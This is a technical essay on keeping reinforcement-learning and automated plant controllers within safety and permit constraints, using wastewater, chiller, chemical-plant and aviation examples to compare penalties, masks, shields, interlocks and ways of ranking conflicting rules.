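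A multiplier that never stops growing often means that no policy can satisfy the constraint. If λ for the monthly ammonia limit is still climbing after a long training run, the engineers should check whether the bacteria can reach 2.0 milligrams per litre at all.

The rule will hold at the works only if training has settled on a policy that complies and the simulated storms resemble the real ones. Even then, the constraint usually limits only an average. If the engineers freeze the policy before they install it, λ stops adjusting too, so a run of breaches in the real well will not raise the penalty for the next one.

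### Ranking the constraints in a campus chiller plant

Designers can avoid some of the weighing by ranking the constraints. The Australian study *A Receding Horizon Reinforcement Learning Framework for Campus Chiller Energy Management* uses this approach for a plant of four chillers that serves up to nine university buildings. Experts ranked the constraints by seriousness, and at each step the reward depends only on the most serious one that the controller has broken. If the cooling supplied doesn't match the demand, or the returning water is outside its temperature range, the controller receives a large negative reward and gets no credit for saving energy. It can receive a positive reward only when it satisfies both hard constraints. The designers treated the other rules as soft and weighted them alongside energy use.

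Over two months, the learned controller used 66.49 megawatt-hours, 28 percent less than the 92.35 used under the existing rules. A simpler learned controller that did not plan ahead used 74.15. These savings appear to have been calculated with a model of the plant, with power curves fitted mostly to each chiller's records, so they are not comparable with BCOOLER's measured savings.

Both the new controller and the old rules kept the water within its temperature limits. The new controller's breaches of the minimum load, which is 20 percent of a chiller's capacity, happened when the buildings needed less than 300 kilowatts of cooling. Three of the chillers have a capacity of 1,700 kilowatts, so their minimum is 340. The fourth has a capacity of 710 and could have supplied 300 kilowatts at 42 percent load, so the controller seems to have had an option within the published limits that it did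 not use. Such breaches are to be expected because the minimum load was one of the soft constraints.

The ranking doesn't make the top constraints strictly hard, because the controller still maximises a total over many steps. If a breach loses 100 points now but leads to an extra point in each of the next 200 steps, the total is higher with the breach.

### Standard algorithms on tightly constrained problems

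Most tests of safe reinforcement learning use simulated robots. *SafeOR-Gym* (Ramanujam, Elyoumi and colleagues, 2025) presents nine planning and scheduling problems closer to those of a plant or a power grid, and tests eight standard algorithms on them. Some use a Lagrange multiplier. Others restrict each policy update, or switch to reducing constraint violations whenever these exceed the allowed limit.

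A problem counted as solved if at least one algorithm came within 35 percent of the best possible reward and kept its violation score below 25. By this standard, the algorithms solved five problems: managing stock, maintaining compressors, scheduling generators, running batteries on a grid, and planning new power stations. They failed on four: blending liquids, scheduling an air separation plant, and two versions of a batch-production problem with shared equipment.

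On the blending problem, five of the eight algorithms earned almost no reward and still had violation scores between 180 and 270. The other three had violation scores above 32,000, and one of those also earned no reward. On the two batch problems, every algorithm had a violation score between 71 and 84. Ordinary optimisation software can satisfy every constraint and solve the deterministic problems exactly, which is how Ramanujam and colleagues obtained the best possible rewards.

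They attribute the failures mainly to on-off decisions and to constraints that link one period with another. A small change in a command can start a different task, which occupies a machine that another task needs three hours later. Learning algorithms of this kind improve a policy in small steps and have trouble when a small step turns a legal plan into an illegal one. Many SOPs consist largely of such on-off decisions. The label "solved" is also too generous here, because a violation score of 20 would be unacceptable for a hard limit.

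### Masking and projection

A safety filter sits between the controller and the plant and blocks or corrects commands that would break a constraint. Enforcing the constraint no longer depends on how well the controller has learned. BCOOLER's filter compared a predicted reading with the limit, but some rules can be checked without a prediction.

Masking works well when the controller chooses from a short list of commands. A learned policy often gives each command a probability, for example 50 percent for starting a pump, 30 percent for changing nothing and 20 percent for stopping one. If every pump has used its six permitted starts for the hour, the mask sets the probability of a start to zero and rescales the other two to 60 and 40 percent. The controller then cannot choose a start, even at the beginning of training.

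For an action constraint, this guarantee needs correct records but no plant model. If an electrician starts a pump from the local panel and the log doesn't record it, the mask will allow a seventh start. Similarly, the mask that keeps a pump off while its discharge valve is shut is only as reliable as the valve's position switch.

Settings that vary continuously, such as speeds and flows, have too many values to list. A projection replaces the proposed command u with the nearest allowed one:

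minimise ‖v − u‖² over all allowed commands v

Suppose the well needs a total pumping rate of at least 0.167 cubic metres per second, and the controller proposes 0.12 from one pump and 0.02 from another, which is 0.027 too low. The projection adds half of the shortfall to each pump, giving 0.1335 and 0.0335. This nearest command doesn't necessarily use the least electricity, since leaving the second pump off and running the first one harder might use less.

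The sum also changes if the second pump can't run below 0.05. That pump must then be off or run at 0.05 or more, and the nearest allowed command is 0.12 for the first pump and 0.05 for the second. With two pumps, a program can try both cases. With thirty machines that are each on or off, it would have to search about a billion combinations or settle for an approximate answer.

For a rule about commands, the projection works whenever at least one allowed command exists. For a rule about the plant's state, such as the well level, the projection is also only as reliable as the inflow forecast used to calculate 0.167.

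Designers also take shortcuts in computing the correction. In SafeOR-Gym's batch problems, the simulator cuts each task back to what the stock of materials allows, but it does so for each task separately. If 100 kilograms are available and two tasks each require 80, both pass, and together they use 160. Ramanujam and colleagues conclude more generally that correcting commands after the controller proposes them cannot guarantee a feasible result.

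The controller should be trained with the filter in place and receive the corrected command as feedback. Otherwise, when it proposes 0.02 and the filter sends 0.05, the training program credits the result to 0.02. SafeOR-Gym's simulator adds a penalty that grows with the size of the correction, which encourages the controller to propose allowed commands. Plant staff can also monitor the size of the corrections, because a controller whose commands need more correction every week has probably met conditions it wasn't trained for.

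### Shields and predictive filters

A filter that looks only one step ahead can let the plant reach a state from which no command can prevent a breach of the limit. Suppose one pump at the works is running and lifts 0.15 cubic metres per second, and a second would add the same amount but needs two minutes to reach full flow. In the heaviest rain, the inflow is 0.25 cubic metres per second, so the level rises by 0.15 metres a minute until the second pump is ready. At 2.80 metres, the filter would allow another minute's wait, because the level would reach only 2.95, which is still below the limit. But it would already be too late to start the second pump, because the level would rise to 3.10 before the pump took effect.

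In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2018), Alshiekh and colleagues proposed computing a filter, which they called a shield, in advance from rules written in temporal logic. The computation treats the problem as a game in which the controller picks commands and the environment produces the worst inflow the model allows. It finds the states from which the controller can always avoid a breach, and the shield permits only commands that lead to those states.

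The second pump can be started safely at well levels up to 2.70 metres, since 2.70 plus 0.30 is exactly 3.0. Waiting a minute is therefore safe only up to 2.55. Between 2.55 and 2.70, the shield permits only the start command. Above 2.70, it can't guarantee safety, so it has to keep the level from rising that far. The shield can either give the controller a list of safe commands to choose from or let it choose freely and replace any unsafe choice.

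This protection applies to any policy, including an untrained one. It depends on the inflow never exceeding 0.25, the pump taking no more than two minutes, and the level sensor being accurate. If the pump wears and needs three minutes, the shield is wrong until someone recomputes it.

The other difficulty is size, because the shield has to distinguish every situation that matters to the rules, including when each pump last started. Counted by the minute, a limit of six starts in any hour allows more than 50 million patterns of recent starts for a single pump. The stricter substitute, ten minutes between starts of the same pump, needs only eleven cases, one for each minute from zero to nine since the last start and one for ten or more. This substitute might make the computation possible, although it looked like a needless loss of flexibility when the rule was considered alone.

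A predictive filter looks ahead while the plant is running. Every minute, it searches for a continuation of the controller's proposed command that keeps the plant within all limits for, say, the next hour and ends in a state the plant can hold. If it finds one, it sends the command and stores the continuation. If it doesn't, it looks for the nearest command that has one, and if that fails too, it carries out the continuation stored a minute earlier. As long as the model is right, a plant that starts with a safe continuation will therefore always have one.

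The predictive filter can use the current forecast, whereas the shield had to prepare for the worst rain. If the forecast inflow is 0.18, the level rises by only 0.045 metres a minute, and the filter lets the controller wait at 2.60, which the shield would not allow. If a cloudburst then brings 0.25, the level peaks at 3.05. To prevent this, the filter has to plan for the largest forecast error it is meant to withstand, which makes it more cautious and so more like the shield.

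Pan and colleagues tested a predictive controller, which plans with an explicit model much as a predictive safety filter does, in a simulated batch reactor with random disturbances. The controller kept one of the limits only on average, and 66 percent of its runs broke the constraints. A learned controller broke them in 44 percent of runs without a safety margin, and in 9 percent after the researchers tightened its limits to allow for the disturbances. None of these controllers was a safety filter, but a predictive filter that plans for average disturbances would have the same weakness as the predictive controller.

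### Learning only the numbers in a procedure

A filter leaves the controller free to run the plant in its own way within the limits. Many managers would prefer it to follow the procedure they have already approved. In that case, the program can carry out the written procedure step by step and let the controller choose only the values the steps need.

*Optimizing Operation Recipes with Reinforcement Learning for Safe and Interpretable Control* (Brandner and Lucia, 2025) illustrates the idea with a tank. The recipe starts the feed pump at rate θ₁, waits until the level reaches θ₂, stops the pump and waits for a time θ₃, opens the outlet valve to θ₄ percent, and waits until the level falls below θ₅. The controller sets each of the five values when its step begins, based on the tank's current state. It can't open the outlet before filling the tank, because it has no command for that.

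The order of the steps therefore holds as long as the program that carries them out is correct, and no plant model is needed. Keeping the level within a limit also requires every *combination* of values that the controller may choose to be safe, which experience with single values doesn't establish. For example, operators may have filled the tank slowly to 2.8 metres and quickly to 2.0 metres for years. If the level rises another 0.3 metres after a fast feed stops, stopping a fast feed at 2.8 metres results in a level of 3.1 metres, even though operators have used both that feed rate and that stopping level before.

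Brandner and Lucia tested the method on a simulated reactor that makes a polymer in batches. Their recipe has three phases and increases the feed during the first two, while simple controllers regulate the temperature throughout. The recipe contains 14 values, including feed rates, target temperatures and temperature controller settings. They trained policies for three goals: making the most product, finishing the batch fastest, and both together. The reward also included a high penalty for breaking a constraint.

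They compared these policies with three alternatives on 50 test batches: the same recipe with fixed values chosen by hand, a predictive controller with an exact model of the reactor, and direct reinforcement learning, in which the policy sets the feed and the cooling-water temperatures itself at every moment.

- All three recipe policies finished every batch without breaking a constraint, and were on average more than an hour faster than the fixed recipe.
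- The predictive controller was the fastest, as one would expect with an exact model.
- Of 288 policies trained by direct learning, only 58 finished all 50 batches within five hours each. The best of them broke a constraint in 1.54 percent of the observed states and was slower than the fixed recipe.

These results support keeping the recipe's structure, but Brandner and Lucia based its phases on the behaviour of a predictive controller with the goal of efficient production, so the steps already resembled a near-optimal solution. Tuning an SOP that grew out of thirty years of habit might gain much less. With no breaches in 50 batches, the true breach rate could still be as high as about 6 percent of batches, at 95 percent confidence.

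The method also still needs data. Training levelled off after at most 40,000 iterations. If each iteration sets one of the 14 values, that is almost 2,900 batches, or about a year of continuous production at three hours per batch. A simulator can easily run that many, but they would be an obstacle in a real batch plant, where *Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering* calls the cost of gathering data prohibitive. Brandner and Lucia expect their method to need much less data than direct learning, which is plausible with only 14 decisions per batch, but they give no comparable figure for direct learning.

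The recipe helps a company that has to describe its software's logic to operators, because a supervisor can read "hold this temperature until the feed stops" and object to it, which is impossible with a list of neural-network weights. A network still picks the values, though, so the supervisor can see what the controller will do but not why it chose 14 minutes over 12. The company also gives up any improvement that needs a different order of steps, such as the alternative startup orders for the methane plant.

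### Alarms, interlocks and the operator's switch

All of these arrangements run as software, often on the same computer and with the same sensors as the controller, so plants add equipment that works independently. An alarm alerts an operator when a reading passes a threshold. An interlock automatically forces a machine into a safe state, or prevents it from starting, when a set condition holds. At the works, a float switch at 3.2 metres could start all three pumps through its own wiring, regardless of the controller's commands.

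The interlock works only if the float moves, the pumps have power, and the threshold leaves enough time for the response. None of these conditions depends on a model of the controller. Suppose the water reaches the float switch twice a year and the switch fails once in every hundred times. The well will then overflow about once in 50 years. But if a new controller runs the well closer to its limit to save electricity, and the water reaches the same switch ten times a month, the well will overflow about once a year. The company should therefore record how often the interlock acts, and treat an increase as a fault in the controller even if nothing has overflowed.

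The calculation also holds only if the controller and the interlock fail for separate reasons. If both rely on the same level sensor and it sticks at 2.5 metres, the controller will not pump and the interlock will not trip. Sensor faults do occur in well-run buildings, as in the cooling plant where a chiller's sensor and the master sensor disagreed by 2°F.

An interlock can enforce only simple rules. It can't keep a running total of this month's ammonia or judge whether the weather counts as wet. It also usually responds by shutting the unit down, and restarting the unit brings back the hazards of startup. An interlock is best kept as a backup to the other arrangements, for the few limits where a breach could hurt someone or destroy equipment.

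### A distillation column in Yokkaichi

The chemical company ENEOS Materials combined several of these arrangements at its plant in Yokkaichi, Japan. The most detailed account, Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant* (2026), reports a talk by Yoshiro Sakura, a manager at the company. Yokogawa, which supplied the technology, sponsored the article and hosted the conference where Sakura spoke.

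The column purifies butadiene, an ingredient of synthetic rubber. Conventional automatic controllers ran most of the process, but operators still adjusted two valves about every 15 minutes to keep the liquid level steady while recovering as much waste heat as possible. ENEOS chose this task because conventional control had not solved it, and left conventional control in place where it worked well.

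The team built a simulator from plant data and trained the controller in it. Engineers then checked its decisions and sent it back for more training if they couldn't explain its behaviour or see a clear energy benefit. For the next six months, the controller only made recommendations, which operators reviewed and, if they accepted them, entered by hand. After that, the controller operated the valves directly, within rule-based limits on its actions. The plant's existing alarms and interlocks stayed active, and operators could switch the controller off and return to conventional operation at any time.

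The six months of recommendations are probably the part most worth copying. The learned controller in the German research factory looked good in simulation but failed to hold its temperature on the real network. Operators who compare each recommendation with what they would have done can notice such a gap between simulation and reality before it affects the plant.

In January and February 2022, the controller ran the column for 35 days without a manual takeover or any product outside its specification. Over the following year, it handled seasonal temperature changes of about 40°C and used about 40 percent less steam than manual control. According to Sakura, it has been in routine use for more than four years, through regular shutdowns, without problems caused by the model.

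Four years of production is much longer than any of the cooling trials, and a company is unlikely to keep a controller that long if it causes trouble. The 40 percent saving is harder to judge because the figure comes from the plant's owner, in an article the vendor paid for. It also compares the controller with operators adjusting valves by hand, so a better conventional controller might have achieved part of the saving. Control Global doesn't report how often the rule-based limits, alarms or interlocks acted, so we can't tell whether the controller hit its limits every day or never.

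Sakura's principle was that the AI model was "never the only safety barrier". The operator's switch is a barrier only if someone notices the problem in time and can still run the column by hand. After four years of the controller moving the valves, operators need regular practice to keep that skill.

### Matching rules to places

Most rules can act in more than one place, and the important ones should. A sensible division for the wastewater works and the chlorine plant might be the following.

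| Kind of rule | Example | Where it should act | What must be true for it to hold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preference | Pump speed "should" change by at most 5 percent a minute | Penalty in the reward | The penalty exceeds the gain in most situations |
| Limit on commands | At most six starts per pump in any hour | Mask | The log contains every start, including manual ones |
| Limit on a state that changes quickly | Well level at most 3.0 metres | Shield or predictive filter, with a float switch behind it | Inflow and pump response stay within the assumed bounds |
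| Average over a long period | Monthly ammonia at most 2.0 mg/L | Lagrangian training with the remaining budget in the state, plus a filter on that budget | The estimate of the lowest achievable reading is right |
| Order of steps | Valve open before the pump starts | The procedure itself, plus an interlock on the start | The position switch shows the valve's true position |
| Condition on a mode | Storm mode in wet weather and only then | The procedure itself | The flow meter is accurate and the definition of wet weather is right |
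| Limit that protects people or equipment | Maximum pressure in the chlorine vessel | Interlock, with a filter in front of it | Sensor, logic and valve all work and share no fault with the controller |

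## When rules conflict and no action satisfies them all

Masks, filters and procedures only work if the rules permit at least one command, and sometimes they permit none. The wastewater works can't pause while someone decides what to do, because sewage keeps arriving, and keeping the pumps at their current settings also has consequences. The designers therefore have to decide in advance which rule the controller will break, and by how much.

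### Where conflicts come from

Some rules can never be satisfied together. Suppose the manual requires at least one pump to run at all times, so that solids don't settle in the pipe, while a maintenance instruction requires all pumps to stop for ten minutes every night for a valve test. A solver can detect this conflict before the controller is put into service, because no sequence of commands for a whole day satisfies both rules, whatever the weather. To find the conflicting rules in a list of eighty, an engineer removes them one at a time, leaving each rule out if the remaining list is still impossible to satisfy and putting it back if not. The rules left at the end conflict with one another, and dropping any one of them would resolve that conflict. If nobody runs this check, the controller will run out of permitted commands every night. The owners then have to rewrite one of the rules,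 since ranking them would only hide the mistake.

Other rules conflict only in some states. The pumps can stay within the limits on well level and pump speed for years, until a cloudburst brings more water than they can lift at the permitted speed. A solver can search for states in which no command satisfies every rule, but the engineers have to restrict it to plausible weather, or it will return unrealistic cases, such as an inflow of 10 cubic metres per second. Replaying old storms avoids such cases but finds only the conflicts that past weather would have caused. During operation, these conflicts appear and disappear as conditions change, as some did at the cooling plants. Rewording the rules will not remove them, so the owners have to decide which rule takes priority.

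An earlier action can also cause a conflict by using up an allowance the controller needs later. If the controller has started every pump six times by 14:40 to save electricity, it has no starts left for a cloudburst at 14:45. With two starts in reserve, the same cloudburst would cause no conflict. Tests that begin with reset counters miss this problem, so engineers need long simulations or the backward calculation that a shield uses. After a conflict in operation, they can replay the preceding hours with different commands. If another sequence would have avoided the conflict, the controller needs to plan further ahead or keep a reserve. Until engineers make that change, it still needs a way to choose an action when the rules conflict.

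### One storm, three plans

Imagine a storm at the works on the last day of the month. The remaining ammonia budget allows a reading of 2.6 milligrams per litre, and every pump has used its six starts for the hour. There is an emergency gate that sends sewage straight to the river, which the permit forbids. The controller has three plans, with invented figures:

- Plan A runs all the pumps continuously. The sewage passes through the tanks too fast for the bacteria, and ammonia reaches 3.0.
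- Plan B switches pumps on and off to even out the flow. Ammonia reaches only 2.7, but the plan needs three extra starts.
- Plan C opens the gate briefly and spills 5 cubic metres, which keeps ammonia at 2.6.

| Plan | Spill (m³) | Ammonia excess (mg/L) | Extra pump starts | Total with weights 1, 20 and 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0.4 | 0 | 8 |
| B | 0 | 0.1 | 3 | 11 |
| C | 5 | 0 | 0 | 5 |

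### Slack variables and weights

The last column comes from the most common method. The engineer adds a slack variable to each rule, a number that measures how far the controller may overstep it. The ammonia rule becomes

reading ≤ 2.6 + s, with s ≥ 0

and the controller minimises its running cost plus a weight times each slack. Some plan is now always available. With weights of 1 per cubic metre, 20 per milligram and 3 per start (and equal running costs), the controller spills the sewage. These weights make one pump start as bad as three cubic metres of raw sewage, which probably nobody intended.

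Weights that give the intended answer in one storm can give the wrong one in another. Weights of 3, 40 and 3 give totals of 16, 13 and 15, so the controller picks B. But if the storm is slightly weaker and the gate would release 4 cubic metres instead of 5, plan C's total falls to 12, so the controller picks C and spills again.

*Weight Certificates for Convex Multi-Objective MPC* (Hajieghrary, Walter and colleagues, 2026) found the same problem in driving data. The paper works out when a weighted sum gives the same answer as a strict ranking of safety, legal and comfort rules, then examines moments from recorded traffic in 14 types of situation. No episode had a single set of weights that reproduced the ranking at every sampled moment. Weights fitted to one moment were valid at another in 85 of 219 comparisons. In one episode sampled every tenth of a second, they were still valid at the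 next sample in only 9 of 82 cases.

The usual advice is to give each level of rules a much larger weight than the level below it, such as 1,000, 100 and 10. In nine of the eleven situations where researchers could fit weights reliably, the fitted weights for the three levels were equal or differed by a factor of about two. The researchers all work for Torc Robotics, a subsidiary of Daimler Truck, and they tested a research prototype in simulation. Conditions at a sewage works change far more slowly than traffic, so its weights might stay suitable for longer, but I wouldn't assume that they stay suitable for a whole storm.

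The form of the penalty also affects whether the excess reaches zero. Suppose each milligram of excess ammonia saves 6 dollars of compressed air. With a penalty of w·s on an excess of s milligrams, any weight w above 6 keeps the excess at zero whenever that is possible. With a squared penalty, w·s², the excess that minimizes total cost is 6/(2w), which is 0.03 for a weight of 100 and 0.003 for a weight of 1,000. It never reaches zero, because the squared penalty for a small enough breach is always less than the savings.

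Designers still use squares, because optimisation software handles them more reliably. Hajieghrary, Walter and colleagues (2026) chose them for this reason in *Real-Time Rulebook-Aware Nonlinear MPC for Autonomous Driving with Priority-Biased Tiered Slacks*, which describes a driving controller with four tiers of rules: safety, regulation, comfort and efficiency. They acknowledge that the weights push breaches towards the lower tiers but don't enforce the ranking. In 150 simulated traffic scenarios, average compliance with sixteen safety and regulatory rules was within 0.04 percentage points of the recorded human drivers', although compliance with the speed limit fell by 2.3 points. The controller also logs the size of every breach in each cycle. A plant could do the same with any method, so that an engineer can see which rule was breached.

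### Strict priority and tolerance bands

A strict (lexicographic) priority order works like alphabetical order. The controller first finds the smallest possible spill and discards every plan with a larger one, which removes C. Among the remaining plans it minimises ammonia, which removes A and leaves B. It would compare pump starts only to break a tie, and running costs last.

This takes one optimisation per level plus one for the running costs. Hajieghrary and colleagues consider that too slow for a vehicle that decides 10 to 100 times a second. A plant that decides once a minute has ample time for four optimisations, so the main practical argument for weights is weak there.

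The stronger objection is that a trivial gain on the top rule outweighs any loss on the rules below it. If plan B spilled a single litre, the controller would have to choose A, even if A's ammonia excess were 40 instead of 0.4. The problem is worse with forecasts, because nearly every plan carries some small chance of a spill. Expected spills will therefore almost never be exactly equal, and the ammonia rule might never affect the choice.

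The usual reply is a tolerance band, within which the controller treats two results as equal. With a tolerance of 0.1 cubic metres, plan B's litre no longer counts against it. But comparing plans in pairs this way can go round in a circle. Suppose the tolerance is 1 cubic metre and the plans are:

| Plan | Spill (m³) | Ammonia excess (mg/L) |
|---|---|---|
| P | 0 | 0.4 |
| Q | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| R | 1.6 | 0 |

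Q beats P because their spills count as equal and Q has lower ammonia. R beats Q for the same reason. But P beats R, because their spills differ by more than 1 cubic metre. The engineer can avoid this cycle by measuring the band from the best achievable result. The smallest spill is 0, so the controller keeps every plan that spills up to 1 cubic metre, which leaves P and Q, and then picks Q for its lower ammonia.

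Choosing the width of the band means deciding how much of one harm to accept in exchange for less of another. In the original storm, a band of 5 cubic metres would keep plan C under consideration, and C would be chosen. Hajieghrary and colleagues also use tolerances when they compare controllers, and they checked that multiplying all of them by ten left their conclusions unchanged. A plant should run the same check on its own past storms before relying on a band.

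### Minimum-violation planning

Conventional planning programs look for a plan that satisfies every rule and report failure if there is none. Minimum-violation planning looks for the plan that breaks the rules least. *Minimum-violation LTL Planning with Conflicting Specifications* (Tůmová, Reyes Castro and colleagues, 2013) proposes a version for robots in which each rule is a formula in temporal logic with a reward attached. A plan earns the reward for each formula it satisfies, and the program finds the plan with the largest total in a single search. Trying every combination of twenty rules separately would take about a million searches.

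With rewards of 4 for no spill, 2 for the ammonia limit and 1 for the start limit, plan A earns 5, plan B earns 4 and plan C earns 3. The controller picks A, whereas strict priority picked B and the first set of weights picked C. A and B both lose the ammonia reward, because an excess of 0.1 loses the full reward, just as an excess of 0.4 does. B also loses the reward for pump starts. This scoring suits rules where any breach is equally bad, such as a rule against starting a pump against a closed valve. It works poorly for "always" rules over long periods. If the formula covers the whole month, one breach on the 3rd forfeits the reward, so complying on the 4th cannot raise the score.

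Other planners therefore measure the size of each breach. *Lexicographic Minimum-Violation Motion Planning using Signal Temporal Logic* (2026) combines minimum-violation planning, a strict ordering of the rules, and signal temporal logic, which the works used for its valve rule.

### Rulebooks

All these methods need a complete set of weights, rewards or ranks. In practice the owners may agree that sewage and ammonia both matter more than pump starts and have no agreed view on sewage against ammonia. Censi, Slutsky and colleagues (2019), in *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks*, designed a method for this at the self-driving company nuTonomy. Each rule r assigns every outcome a number, which is 0 for full compliance and larger for worse breaches. A rulebook is a set of such rules with a partial order of priority. Outcome x is at least as good as outcome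 y if

for every rule r with r(x) > r(y), there is a higher-priority rule r′ with r′(x) < r′(y)

In words, x may do worse on a rule only if it does better on a more important one.

In the storm example, the definition makes B better than A because B's extra starts come with less ammonia. B and C are not comparable, because B has more ammonia, C has more spilled sewage, and neither of those rules ranks above the other. The rulebook eliminates A but leaves the owners to decide whether ammonia or spilled sewage matters more, a question that a set of weights would have settled without anyone noticing.

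A complete ranking turns a rulebook into a strict priority order. A company can combine rules of equal rank in a weighted sum, so it can use weights where it is willing to trade one rule off against another and a strict order elsewhere. Censi and colleagues prove that three changes preserve every earlier strict preference: ranking two previously unranked rules, merging rules of equal rank, and adding a new rule at the bottom. Adding a rule higher up can reverse earlier choices, so a plant should review the addition as a change to the whole set.

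No problem is infeasible under this method, because the controller always looks for the least bad outcome. That is useful in a storm, but it also removes the warning that an infeasible problem would give. A controller with the two contradictory pump rules would break one of them every night without reporting a fault, so the engineers still have to check the list for contradictions first.

nuTonomy's production code had about 15 rules, and Censi and colleagues estimated that complete coverage of driving in Massachusetts or Singapore would take about 200, in about a dozen priority groups. Their developers also had to settle every open comparison before a car could plan with the rules. The partial order helps people to agree on a specification, but a controller that has to act still needs an answer.

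Later work goes beyond a fixed ranking of known outcomes. *Risk-Aware Rulebooks for Multi-Objective Trajectory Evaluation under Uncertainty* (2026) extends the method to uncertain outcomes, and *Risk-Aware Optimal Control with Rulebooks* (2026) applies the extended rulebooks to control. The works would need something similar, because the 5 cubic metres in plan C are only a forecast. *ScenicRules* (2026), a benchmark for automated driving, lets the ranking depend on the situation. For example, an ambulance on duty may rank progress above the rules on road use and drive against the traffic. A works could likewise rank spills higher in the months when people swim downstream.

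### The collision over Überlingen

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Tupolev passenger aircraft and a Boeing cargo aircraft were approaching each other at 36,000 feet over southern Germany. Both carried TCAS, an onboard system that detects nearby aircraft and, as a last resort, issues a "resolution advisory" to climb or descend. The two systems coordinate so that one crew receives an advisory to climb and the other to descend.

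*Tupolev TU154M and Boeing 757-200*, an account by the US aviation regulator, the FAA, describes a midair collision after one crew received conflicting instructions. At 21:34:49 the air traffic controller told the Tupolev's crew to descend. Seven seconds later, TCAS, the onboard collision-avoidance system, advised them to climb and the Boeing's crew to descend. The Tupolev's copilot pointed out the contradiction, and the commander replied that the controller was guiding them down. The Boeing's crew followed TCAS. Both aircraft descended, and at 21:35:32 they collided at 34,890 feet, killing all 71 people on board.

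Both crews had followed their own procedures. The Tupolev's flight manual treated the controller's instructions as the most important tool and TCAS as an additional one. The Boeing operator's manual was based on FAA guidance, which put the TCAS advisory first. According to FlightGlobal's *Only the crew of 757 involved in Ueberlingen collision avoids criticism*, German investigators found that ambiguous international regulations had led national regulators and manufacturers to interpret them differently.

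Either order of priority would probably have prevented the collision if both crews had followed it. If TCAS had taken priority, the Tupolev would have climbed. If the controller had, the Boeing, which he had not told to descend, would have stayed about 1,100 feet above the point where the Tupolev was hit. The lack of a stated order wasn't the only cause. A single controller was covering two workstations, and maintenance had disabled his visual conflict alert and the telephones. The same conflict had already arisen in January 2001, when a Japanese Boeing 747 descended on a controller's instruction against its TCAS advisory and narrowly missed another airliner.

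In October 2002 the German investigators recommended that the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) give resolution advisories priority over controllers' instructions. ICAO adopted changes in March 2003 that stressed following the advisory and never manoeuvring against it, and they applied from 27 November 2003. The British version of the rule today, UK CAA's *SERA.11014 ACAS resolution advisory (RA)*, does much more than rank two sources:

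- Pilots must follow the advisory immediately, even against a controller's instruction, unless doing so would endanger the aircraft.
- They must notify the controller as soon as their workload permits.
- Once a pilot reports an advisory, the controller may not try to change the flight path until the pilot reports that the conflict is over.
- The pilots must then promptly return to the controller's instruction.

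The priority of rules also depends on the current state. *ACAS Bulletin 22* states that pilots must still follow the controller's instructions after a traffic warning, and that the priority changes only when TCAS issues a resolution advisory. An engineer who ranks rules for a plant should likewise specify what triggers the exception, when it ends, and what everyone else must do in the meantime.

A clear rule did not produce reliable compliance. Eurocontrol, the European air traffic organisation, later analysed twelve months of radar data. *TCAS Needs Your Help!*, an appeal from the controllers' federation IFATCA, reports that crews followed only 38 percent of advisories correctly and manoeuvred in the opposite direction in 34 percent. The wording of some manuals may be part of the reason. EASA, the EU's aviation safety agency, warned that crews might read them as permission to disregard an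 advisory because of what they could see. An automated controller would at least apply the stated order every time, including in cases that its authors had not foreseen.

### Law, plant safety and the right to rank

One way to resolve a conflict is to rank rules by source, with the law above the company's procedures. The company can't authorise a breach of its permit, and a plant that is allowed to put its own procedures first will find safety reasons for whatever is cheap. This ranking works for the pump starts in the storm, because a limit that protects motors should give way to a permit.

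Now suppose an electrician is working on a pump, and the plant's safety procedure keeps that pump switched off. Restarting it would prevent the spill. No sensible regulator would want the controller to restart it, and the procedure is probably also a legal duty under workplace safety law. Legal rules are sometimes written to rank below safety too. UK CAA's *SERA.3201 General* provides that nothing in the rules of the air relieves a pilot of the responsibility to take whatever action will best avert a collision. I think the better order puts rules that protect people first, whatever their source, then the remaining legal limits, with any exceptions in the law, and then the company's rules on equipment and cost. A rule should count as a safety rule only if breaking it would create an identifiable danger to someone. Otherwise, managers will apply the label to every rule they want to protect.

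Engineers should not decide alone how to rank conflicting rules. In one simulation by Censi and colleagues, two vehicles suddenly appeared about 12 metres ahead of a car, too close for it to avoid a collision. When the only rule was against collisions, the car swerved into the opposite lane, where it had more room to brake and would hit the other vehicle more slowly. When the researchers gave higher priority to avoiding collisions that would be the car's fault than to avoiding those caused by others, the car stayed in its lane, where the impact was harder. They concluded that national or global regulations should set priorities concerning safety and liability, after public debate.

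For a plant, a workable test is that a person may rank a rule below another only if they could authorise a breach of it. The plant manager can therefore put the rule on pump starts last. The regulator should decide between the sewage and ammonia limits, since both come from the permit, and the company should ask in dry weather. The regulator may well reply that the company must comply with both. The company then still has to choose, and it should record who chose and why.

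The time available determines whether that choice can wait until the rules conflict. The crews over Überlingen had 36 seconds between the advisory and the collision, too little to work out whose instruction took priority. At the works, the person on duty may have ten minutes before the gate has to open, so the controller can ask them to choose between plans B and C. It needs a default only in case nobody answers.

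## When following the procedure would do harm

A controller can follow every rule and still do harm. Suppose the SOP for the chlorine tank at the sewage works requires the pump to speed up by 5 percentage points a minute whenever the residual reads below 0.10 milligrams per litre. One night, dirt blocks the tube that carries water to the analyser, and the reading falls to 0.02. The true residual is still 0.15, and the pump is running at 40 percent of full speed. A controller that follows the SOP reaches full speed in twelve minutes. If the residual rises in proportion to the speed, it passes the permit's daily maximum of 0.31 in the ninth minute and ends near 0.38. The controller faces no conflict between rules, because the only reading it receives is 0.02.

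An experienced operator would probably notice that the reading had not changed when the dose doubled, and would return the pump to 40 percent, which breaks the SOP but serves its purpose.

### Rules as generalisations

In *Rules and the Rule of Law*, Schauer (1991) explains why this can happen with almost any rule, summarising the account in his book *Playing by the Rules*. A rule generalises about which cases serve its purpose. For example, a restaurant that wants to keep out annoying animals puts up a "No dogs allowed" sign. The sign is over-inclusive because it keeps out a well-behaved guide dog, and under-inclusive because it does not keep out bears or pigs.

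The chlorine rule is based on the generalisation that a low reading means too little chlorine. It is over-inclusive on the night of the blocked tube. It is under-inclusive if the analyser sticks at 0.15 while the true residual falls to zero, because it then requires no extra chlorine even though live bacteria are reaching the river. The plant could add clauses for both faults, but Schauer points out that even a rule that seems to fit its purpose perfectly can encounter a case nobody imagined.

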